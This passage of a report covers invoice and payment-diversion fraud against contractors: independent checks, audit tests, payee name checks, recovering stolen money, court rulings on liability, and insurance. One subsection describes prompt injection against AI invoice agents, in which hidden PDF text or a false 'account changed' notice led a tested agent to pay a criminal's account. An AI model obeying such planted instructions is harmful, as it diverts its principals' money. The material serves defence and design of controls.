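Suppose a call-back and a second approval each miss one fraud in ten. If they fail independently, one fraud in 100 gets past both. But if the approver relies on the clerk's note that the call went well, the approval will fail whenever the call-back does, and one fraud in ten will get through. A company can judge whether two checks are independent by asking what a criminal would have to control to pass both.

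| Checks | What a criminal needs to pass them |
|---|---|
| A signed form and an emailed confirmation | The supplier's mailbox |
| A video call with the chief executive and a lawyer | Two convincing imitations |
| A call-back, then an approver who reads the clerk's note | A false number in the supplier record |
| A call-back, then an approver who compares the number with the signed contract | Control of the supplier's real phone line, or an accomplice there |
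| Dual authorisation by two people who were on the same false call | One convincing call |
| Dual authorisation by one person who was on the call and another who telephones the executive | The false call and control of the executive's real phone |

More approvals don't necessarily help, because a good imitation will get past every approver who checks only whether the invoice looks right. A company in the AFP survey said that a criminal had taken over a supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which went through "all approval steps".

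### AI agents that process invoices

If an accounts department uses an AI agent to read invoices, match them with orders and prepare payments, a criminal may be able to divert money without deceiving any employee. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a document together, and may follow an instruction that a criminal has placed in the document. Researchers call this prompt injection.

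An employee who looks at the invoice may be unable to see the instruction that the agent read. *CrackedPDFs* describes how text that is invisible on the page can still reach the model, because software extracts a PDF's text separately from what appears on the screen. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool that detects such hidden text and rarely raises false alarms.

Other attacks use visible text. In a test reported in *AutoDojo* (2026), an agent paid a false account because a bill included a notice that the payment destination had changed. The same lie also fools human clerks. A filter meant to catch malicious instructions let the bill through, and a search for hidden text would have missed the notice too.

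Another defence converts each document into an image, so that the model receives only what a person would see. But in one task in *Render Before Reading* (2026), a false invoice worked on three of four models when they read it as an image, and on all four when they read it as text. The same kind of invoice also worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, although more elaborate attacks often failed. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may be more resistant, but a company shouldn't need to rely on that.

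A safer design prevents the agent from choosing the account. The agent can propose a payment to a supplier, but the payment system takes the account number from the approved supplier record. A false instruction might still cause the agent to overpay a real supplier, but it couldn't divert the money to a new account.

The agent may draft a change to the supplier record, but it should not have permission to save changes or mark a call-back as complete. A second agent is a poor substitute for the human approver because both agents may read the same document and follow the same false instruction.

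AI can still help with checking, for example by flagging an invoice whose account number differs from the supplier record. In the AFP survey, 17% of organisations said they used AI against payment fraud.

### How an auditor would test the controls

An auditor should start with the accounting system's log of changes, because completed forms will not show a change that somebody made without a form.

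| Control | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Record of requests | Compare the system's log of changes with the record of requests | A change that nobody requested |
| Stop on payments | Compare payment dates with the dates of the checks | A payment to the new account before the call-back |
| Call-back | Match each change with the phone company's call records and the signed contract | No call, or a call to a number from the request |
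| Contact details | List new phone numbers and email addresses that came shortly before a change of account | A new number that nobody verified |
| Notice and first payment | Look for the notice to the old contacts and the date of the first payment | No notice, or no time for the supplier to object |
| Dual authorisation | Try to release a small payment with one login, with the bank's agreement | The payment goes through |
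| Payment limits | Have a senior executive ask by phone for an exception | Somebody grants it |
| Invoice agent | Give a test copy of the system a harmless invoice with a new account number | The agent pays that account or changes the record |

Auditors can miss skipped call-backs if they check only a small sample of changes. If staff skipped the call-back for five of 60 changes, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 39% chance of finding none of the five. With so few changes, the auditor should check them all.

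Auditors should look closely at changes to the records of inactive suppliers. In an older case described by the NHS Counter Fraud Authority, Britain's Department of Health paid £31,960, supposedly to a contractor who had not worked in the relevant department for over a year. The bank details differed from those on the contractor's earlier invoices. Investigators linked both the user profiles behind the change and the recipients of the money to two members of one team. Dual authorisation gives little protection if two insiders work together or one can use another's login, but a call to the real contractor would probably have exposed the fraud.

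Records don't show how staff behave under pressure. The authority's 2026 guidance suggests testing finance teams with fake requests that appear to come from a supplier or a senior employee, by email, phone or video call. The new account given in the test should belong to the company, in case somebody pays into it.

A few successful tests prove little, because a team that fails half the time still has about a 6% chance of passing four in a row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, an auditor would need 29 passes in a row. Most companies won't run that many tests, so they need the phone records as well.

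### How strong the evidence is

No known trial compares companies that use call-backs or dual authorisation with companies that don't. The best-known figures are respondents' own ratings of these controls in AFP's January 2026 survey of 465 treasury staff.

| Control | Organisations that use it | Rate it "very effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Call to an authorised contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
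| Policy for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 58% |
| Ban on starting payments from emails or similar messages | 91% | 53% |
| Senior approval above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
| Passcodes known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |
| Staff training on fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |

These are opinions, and staff who have never lost money may credit whatever controls they have. The 94% is also based on what companies say they do, which may differ from what a busy clerk does. Only 3% of the respondents, about 14 people, worked in construction.

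The evidence is still better for call-backs than for the other checks. In the cases described here, call-backs failed when staff used a false number or gave up because the line was bad, as the principle predicts. Document checks failed in Baltimore even though staff followed the rules. But these are only a few cases, and news outlets seldom report successful call-backs.

The case for dual authorisation is based mainly on how it works and on a few incidents, such as the transfer that the New York investment firm's operations department stopped. The best-known evidence for challenge questions is the Ferrari story. The case for notifying old contacts and holding the first payment is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

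Insurers could provide better evidence because they see many losses and, as DeField and colleagues note, examine companies' controls before selling cover. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) covers more than 100,000 policyholders and finds that 52% of transfer-fraud claims began with BEC and the average loss was £83,000. Its published findings don't separate companies that made call-backs from those that didn't.

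CFO Dive reports that transfer fraud rose from 2.9% to 9.2% of Resilience's insured losses over two years, while the number of such claims fell. Resilience thinks criminals are using AI to pursue fewer, larger thefts. That may be true, but the share would also rise if other losses fell, and the figures don't show which controls the victims had.

Even a breakdown by control could mislead. Suppose that 940 of 1,000 insured companies use call-backs and 60 don't, and each group suffers five thefts. The theft rate would be about 0.5% with call-backs and 8.3% without, but call-backs might look useless because half of the victims used them. Some of the difference in rates might be because companies that use call-backs are more careful in other ways too.

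An insurer could avoid that problem with an experiment. It could recruit 400 contractors, give a random half the procedure and some training, and send all of them a simulated change of bank details some months later. If 40 contractors in the untrained half changed the supplier record and only 10 in the trained half did, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

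## Recovering the money and deciding who bears the loss

If a false account gets past the call-back and the second approver, a payee name check may be the only check left before the money leaves. It compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account. It works however convincing the criminal's email or voice was, but it tests only the name.

### How the payee name check works

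The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists the four possible results: match, close match, no match, and verification not possible. After a close match, the payer sees the real name on the account and then decides whether to pay. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) says minor differences can produce a close match, for example in punctuation, word order or company suffixes such as "GmbH".

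| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| UK | Almost 400 providers offer the check, which covers more than 99% of Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers |
| EU | Euro-area banks have had to offer it free since 9 October 2025 |
| Australia | Banks launched it in July 2025, and payers used it more than 150 million times in the first year |
| US | Banks have no general duty to check the name before a payment |

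A criminal can get around the check by choosing the name as well as the account. For example, an email might say that a contractor's "treasury company" now collects its payments. If the criminal has opened an account in that company's name and the clerk enters it, the check will show a match. Abshier, a lawyer at the US firm Reminger, describes a railway contractor that wired about $44,000 to a stranger "doing business as" Yangtze Railroad Materials. The contractor's real supplier was also called Yangtze. The clerk should take the name from the signed contract and treat a new payee name as seriously as a new account number.

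Scottish public bodies run the check when they add a payee or change a payee's details, according to *ScotPayments Confirmation of Payee driving efficiency and fraud prevention* (Green and Abbott, 2025). That leaves time to telephone the supplier about a warning, which is harder to do on the day a payment is due. EU rules let businesses opt out of the check when they send payments in batches, so a contractor that pays 200 suppliers from one file should find out whether it has opted out.

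### What the name check has achieved

*Shaping payments in Australia*, published by the payments operator Pay.UK, reports that the rate of claims for payments sent to the wrong account in Britain has fallen by 59% since the name check began, and that losses from some types of fraud fell by 20% to 40%. The first figure mostly measures honest mistakes. Finextra's *What Australia’s Confirmation of Payee means for the future of fraud prevention* quotes an industry source who puts the fall in British invoice scams at 32% and the fall in Dutch impersonation fraud at 81%. These are all before-and-after comparisons, and banks introduced other warnings and blocks in the same years, so the figures don't show how much of the fall the name check caused.

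More direct evidence comes from one Australian bank. COBA, the country's association of customer-owned banks, says the bank's customers abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a "no match" result, and that over 10,000 of those, only about 2%, were going to accounts on a list kept by the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange. The rest must be typing errors, genuine payees with unexpected account names, and criminal accounts that nobody had listed yet.

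Most warnings involve genuine payees. In Luxembourg, 14% of checks produced no match and another 7% produced no verification, according to ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*. Suppose a company checks 1,000 changes of bank details, ten of them fraudulent, and all ten produce no match. At Luxembourg's rate, about 139 genuine changes would also produce no match, so about one warning in 15 would involve fraud. A joint venture that trades under one name and banks under another would add to the false alarms.

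Many payers may ignore such warnings. Natixis' *Verification of Payee* says that 80% of 180 million French checks in the first month gave a full or partial match, and that the volume of transfers hardly changed. The bank treats this as good news because banks had feared that nervous customers would abandon their payments. But if the other fifth of checks gave no match, most of those payers presumably went ahead, with or without correcting the name. A company can require a call-back after every result except a full match, so that the decision isn't left to each clerk.

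The largest gap in name checks for project businesses is cross-border payment. Westpac added the check to its corporate payment service in March 2026, but only for accounts in Australia (Westpac, 2026). The EU's scheme had 2,768 providers by April 2026. An extension to other currencies and to countries outside the European Economic Area is planned for November 2027, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026). A German contractor paying a Korean shipyard gets no name check. A criminal can also avoid the check by giving a foreign account for a domestic supplier, so any such request deserves closer scrutiny.

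### The American rules of 2026

The US Federal Reserve has a name-verification tool and is extending it to FedNow, its instant payment service. The consultancy RedCompass Labs says the tool works differently from the British and European checks.

The new obligations come from Nacha, which writes the rules for ACH, the network that handles most routine American bank transfers. Since June 2026, every business that sends ACH payments, whatever its size, has had to maintain procedures for spotting payments made under "false pretenses". The term covers cases where someone misrepresents their identity, their authority to act for someone else or the ownership of an account. Receiving banks must also watch for suspicious payments, such as an unusually large sum arriving in a new or dormant account.

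These rules are weaker than a name check in that they don't require anybody to examine a payment before it goes through. They also don't change who is liable, and they don't apply to wire transfers. But Nacha suggests controls on changes to suppliers' payment details as an example of a suitable procedure, so an American contractor without such controls may be breaking the network's rules as well as risking its money.

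### The first day after a false payment

Al-Shibib and Levine (2026), in *Where the Money Vanishes*, warn construction firms that they are unlikely to recover money unless they report the fraud within 72 hours. In practice the first few hours matter most, and a company should have the following steps written down beforehand:

1. Telephone the bank's fraud department. Ask it to recall the payment and to have the receiving bank freeze the account. Offer to sign an indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if its own customer later sues over the returned money.
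2. Report the theft to the police, however small it is. In the US this means the FBI's online complaint form, with the full transaction details.
3. Stop other payments to the same supplier, and look for other supplier records that changed recently.
4. Telephone the real payee, who may need to warn other customers.
5. Keep the original emails, mailbox logs, payment-system logs and phone records. Nobody should delete the false messages or wipe a computer until an investigator has copied it.
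6. Notify the insurer under every policy that might apply.

A police report can help recover the money as well as start an investigation. If the money has already moved to a second account, the FBI's recovery team can ask that account's bank to freeze it too, which a victim could hardly arrange alone.

Instant transfers leave less time to recover stolen money because they reach the receiving account within seconds. They made up 35.6% of credit transfers in Europe's single payment area in the first quarter of 2026. The European Payments Council is considering a procedure for recovering part of a payment when the criminals have already taken the rest.

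A quick report can still save most of the money. In late January 2026, a waste authority in Vermont received a fraudulent email redirecting payments owed to a construction company, and it sent two payments totalling over $3 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont's *Over $2 Million in Stolen Funds Recovered* (2026) credits the authority's quick report for the recovery of $2.27 million, about three-quarters of the money. The court ordered its release more than five months after the email. A contractor can't always wait that long for payment, so the payer may need cash or credit to cover the debt in the meantime.

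### What the FBI's 58% measures

In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 incidents. Criminals had attempted to take $1.164 billion, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. A company cannot assume it would recover 58% of a diverted payment.

The 3,900 incidents are unusual and equal only about 0.4% of the complaints the FBI received that year. The FBI's team needs a report that arrives early enough and contains usable bank details, so the calculation leaves out the worst cases. The average attempt was about $298,000, more than twice the mean loss in a business email compromise (BEC) complaint.

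The incidents also include several kinds of fraud. Most used to be BEC, but in 2025 the FBI saw a rise in technical support scams and bank account takeovers. Of the 642 incidents with victims aged 60 or over, 104 were BEC or property fraud and 360 were technical support scams or account takeovers. The FBI doesn't publish a separate rate for BEC.

The success rate is also a percentage of dollars rather than victims. If a bank froze all the money from a $5 million theft but nine thefts of $100,000 each were never recovered, the rate would be 85%, although nine of the ten victims got nothing back. The overall rate for critical infrastructure was 56%, but rates for individual sectors ranged from 31% to 100%, as one would expect if a few large cases determine the result.

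Even if every dollar frozen in 2025 had come from BEC, the total would equal only 22% of reported BEC losses. That figure is a rough ceiling, because banks also stop some payments without the FBI. The base case for an attacker's costs assumed that banks stop 40%. At 22%, the smallest payment worth attacking would fall from $556,000 to about $427,000.

Freezing the money doesn't return it to the victim either. Several victims may claim the balance of one account, and a court may have to decide who owns it.

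### How Portland got its money back

The FBI's success story is the recovery of money stolen from the City of Portland, Oregon. The criminal impersonated a project contractor, the joint venture of MWH Constructors and Kiewit that was building the city's $2.1 billion water filtration plant. ENR's *How Portland, Ore., Recovered a Stolen $6.7M Payment Meant for MWH-Kiewit* reconstructs the fraud from court documents.

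In February 2025 Portland introduced a system in which contractors managed their own payment details. Later that month, somebody posing as an MWH manager emailed the city asking it to change the joint venture's bank account, and attached what looked like a bank's confirmation letter. Staff sent a security challenge to the address on file and, when nobody answered, did not make the change.

That check worked, but the impostor then got round it by asking for a password reset link, saying something had gone wrong, and asking for it again. The link the city sent let him into the joint venture's profile, where he entered a new account at Chase. On Friday 21 March the city sent $6.7 million, due to settle the following Tuesday.

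On the Monday, the impostor tried to change the account again. The next day Chase warned the city's bank, Wells Fargo, about possible fraud. Portland's treasurer emailed colleagues at 2:03 p.m. that they had very little time, and at 3:22 p.m. the deputy controller told staff to block the payment. The impostor phoned the accounts department ten times in April to ask where the money was.

ENR suggests that the late change of account raised suspicion. The FBI credits the freeze it had requested in March, when the same account received a Missouri home buyer's money. The freeze led the receiving bank to ask Wells Fargo to confirm the transfer, and Wells Fargo issued a recall. The two explanations are compatible. A city attorney believed that the impostor tried to switch accounts because he had learned that investigators were watching the first one.

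The FBI describes a recall, while the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon says that agents seized $6,748,680 from the account under a warrant on 16 April. Evidently, the recall had not yet returned the money. The city received it in late August, according to *City Recovers $6.7 Million From Scam That Targeted the Water Bureau* (Peel, 2025).

Portland was lucky that the bank told city staff about the theft, which they hadn't noticed. A different receiving account might not have raised an alarm. The account belonged to a New York law firm, which the city sued before learning that the firm was also a victim. A name check when the account details changed would probably have shown that the account didn't belong to the joint venture.

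### Who pays the contractor

When the money isn't recovered, the contractor has done the work without being paid for it, and the payer has already paid once. Each can usually find fault with the other's conduct.

A hacked contractor's joint venture was due a progress payment in one case that its lawyers describe in Martin, Volack and Kuriger (2025), in *Measuring Twice*. The hacker asked the project owner to pay the general contractor instead. The owner asked why, after 29 payments to the joint venture. The hacker then sent a second request that misspelled the joint venture's name and gave an account in Florida, and the owner paid $460,000. The lawyers don't reveal who bore the loss, but they identify three approaches that US courts have taken. Applied to those facts, the approaches could lead to quite different results:

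| Approach | What the court asks | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The contract decides | Did the contractor meet the conditions for payment? | The owner pays the full $460,000 again |
| Ordinary care | Whose carelessness contributed to the loss? | The owner probably pays, because it ignored obvious warnings |
| Comparative fault | How much did each side contribute? | If the owner was 70% to blame, it pays $322,000 |

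A federal court in Maryland took the first approach in 2024. Pontiac Drywall had sent a payment meant for its subcontractor, Jay Worch Electric, to a hacker. The court held that Pontiac still owed the money, even assuming that the subcontractor was responsible for the hack. Venable's *The Subcontractor Performed. The Prime Contractor Paid* (2024) quotes the one exception the court allowed, "express, bargained-for limitations on liability", which a payer would have to negotiate into the contract.

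Other courts ask who could best have prevented the fraud. The leading case is *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), in which one car dealer bought vehicles from another and wired more than $700,000 to a hacker who had got into the seller's email. The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sent the case back because the judge should first have considered how careful each dealer had been.

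An Ohio appeals court applied the same idea in the Yangtze case in April 2026. The trial court had blamed the supplier, whose email account the false messages seemed to come from. Abshier explains that the appeals court reversed because the customer had ignored an unfamiliar payee and a bank in the wrong state after almost two decades of business. The court said the customer should at least have telephoned. But neither side had challenged the rule itself, so the court left open whether Ohio should adopt it.

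An Australian court reached a similar result in *Mobius v. Inoteq* in December 2024. It ordered Inoteq to pay the A$191,859 still owing after Inoteq's bank recovered A$43,541, about 18% of the payment. Inoteq had argued that Mobius should have secured its email. Blackmore explains that Inoteq's expert witness could speak only in general terms, because he didn't know how Mobius's systems worked or what better security would have cost. Inoteq's failure to make a second phone call, by contrast, was obvious.

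That difference in proof probably matters more than the legal theory. A payer usually can't get detailed evidence about a contractor's mailbox without expensive litigation, while its own failure to call is easy to establish. But the rule isn't settled. *Mobius* comes from a low court, and A&O Shearman's *Business email compromise and invoice fraud* notes that the decision doesn't rule out liability for a firm whose breach was reasonably preventable. BLG's *You've got (fraudulent) mail* (2025) says Canadian courts are only beginning to address the question.

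The payer lost in all of these cases that reached a final decision, but none involved a payer that had called a number on file and received a clear confirmation. Such a payer would have a strong argument in a court that compares how careful each party was, but might still have to pay twice if the court looks only at the contract.

### Why the receiving bank seldom pays

A payer that has lost a dispute with the contractor may try to recover the money from the bank that received it. Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, tried this after sending four payments totalling $558,868.71 to what it thought was its steel supplier's new account. The account belonged to a credit union customer who had answered a job advertisement and believed the transfers were for property deals.

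For each payment, the credit union's software recorded that the payee's name didn't match the account holder's. But it produced hundreds or thousands of such warnings a day, many of them about a missing initial, and nobody read them. A trial judge held the credit union liable because it had no reasonable system for acting on the warnings.

In *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed that judgment. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a receiving bank can rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name belongs to somebody else, and an unread warning doesn't count as actual knowledge. The court reasoned that banks couldn't process billions of transfers if they had to investigate every misspelling, and that the payer could have avoided the loss by confirming the number. The Supreme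 Court declined to hear the case in October 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025).

The argument about volume is a good one, but the rule gives banks a reason to ignore their own warnings, because reading them may give a bank the knowledge that makes it liable. Nacha's new duty to monitor incoming payments counters that incentive, though without giving victims a right to compensation. A name check is a neater solution because it shows the mismatch to the payer before the money leaves, and the payer knows which differences matter.

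Suing a payment company in England can be unattractive even for victims with an arguable case. In 2026 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim against the payment institution Moorwand. According to Wright, in *Moorwand Ltd v Hamblin & Ors*, the judges pointed out that about £1 million had gone on costs in a dispute over just under £160,000.

### Which firms British reimbursement rules exclude

Since October 2024, British rules have required banks and other payment firms to reimburse many victims who were tricked into authorising a transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, up to £85,000 a claim. The rules cover consumers, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

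The rules therefore exclude almost every main contractor, engineering consultancy, shipyard and public client. Even a builder with 12 employees is excluded. A scaffolding firm with six employees may qualify, but only if it made the payment. If a large contractor sends money owed to the scaffolder to a criminal, the contractor would have to make the claim, and it is too big to qualify. The rules also don't cover payments to accounts abroad.

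### What insurance covers

Cover for payment diversion is often much smaller than the policy's headline limit. Perry & Perry Builders, a Texas steel erector, sent $870,000 to criminals in two payments minutes apart in December 2023 and recovered none of it. Its insurer paid $250,000. The company asked for another $250,000, arguing that it had suffered two thefts, but a federal judge held that $250,000 was the maximum for all such losses in the policy period. ENR's *Dual Email and Telephone Fraud Diverted $870,000 in Payments* attributes this to a sub-limit, a lower cap within a policy for one type of loss.

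If a company with a $250,000 sub-limit lost a single $900,000 progress payment to fraud, $650,000 would be uninsured, even though the sub-limit is higher than the average loss from such frauds in 2024, which research cited by ENR puts at under $175,000.

Insurers may also refuse to pay if staff skipped a required check. Al-Shibib and Levine list common conditions:

- a call to a number that the supplier had already agreed
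- a record of that call, made at the time
- a request on the supplier's letterhead
- a waiting period before the first payment to a new account

The Perry & Perry office manager called the number in the fraudulent email, so she would have failed the first condition if the policy had contained it. A contractor should copy the conditions into its own payment procedure so that its clerks, and not only the insurance broker, know what they require.

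A claim can fail for other reasons too. Wood (2025) reports in *Email Hack Info Dooms Coverage Bid For Fraudulent Payment* that a construction management company was refused cover for a $673,000 reimbursement claim over a fraudulent payment. Al-Shibib and Levine advise notifying insurers under both crime and cyber policies, since some courts have allowed recovery under general computer-fraud cover. Their firm represents policyholders, so they naturally favour broad readings, but an extra notice takes little effort.

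### Whether a cloned voice changes the answer

None of these rulings depended on a cloned voice. Perry & Perry comes closest, because someone impersonated the supplier's finance chief on the phone. ENR doesn't say the voice was synthetic, and the judge only had to decide how much the policy paid.

A cloned voice could help a payer in a court that asks whether the payer took ordinary care. A bookkeeper who acted on what sounded exactly like the site manager has a better excuse than one who missed a misspelled domain. That excuse will probably weaken as voice cloning becomes widely known, since a court could find that a careful business no longer treats a familiar voice as proof. The excuse wouldn't help in a court that considers only whether the contractor has received its money.

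In 2024 the insurer Coalition introduced an endorsement, or addition to a policy, that expressly covers fraudulent payment instructions sent using deepfakes. This settles whether a fake voice counts as an instruction, but it doesn't raise a sub-limit or waive a call-back requirement. A company whose policy refers only to email or written instructions should ask for a similar addition.

### Contract terms that settle the question early

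The parties can avoid much of this uncertainty when they sign the contract. HWL Ebsworth's *BEC scams* recommends a fixed bank account that the supplier can change only after personal verification. Martin and colleagues suggest that the payer always call a live person at the payee and that the two sides share a code.

A useful clause also extends the payment date while the payer checks a change of payment details, so that the check doesn't lead to a late-payment penalty.

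The clause should then say who bears the loss. Under one fair arrangement, a payer who completes the agreed call has discharged the debt, even if the money goes to a fraudster, while a payer who skips the call must pay again. This rewards the party that can stop the fraud most easily, and gives the contractor a reason to keep its contact list accurate and tell its staff why a client might call.

HWL Ebsworth also advises buyers to demand a security warranty and an indemnity against losses from a breach of the seller's systems. These make more sense when the seller is a large contractor than when it is a small subcontractor. A scaffolding firm with $50,000 in the bank couldn't cover a $900,000 loss, and if the claim put it out of business, the main contractor would have to find another firm to put up the scaffolding.

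One contractor known to Martin and colleagues writes to its clients every six months to say that its bank details haven't changed and that it will never change them by email. The letter also names an employee to call with questions. A criminal could forge such a letter, so clients should still call the number in the signed contract.
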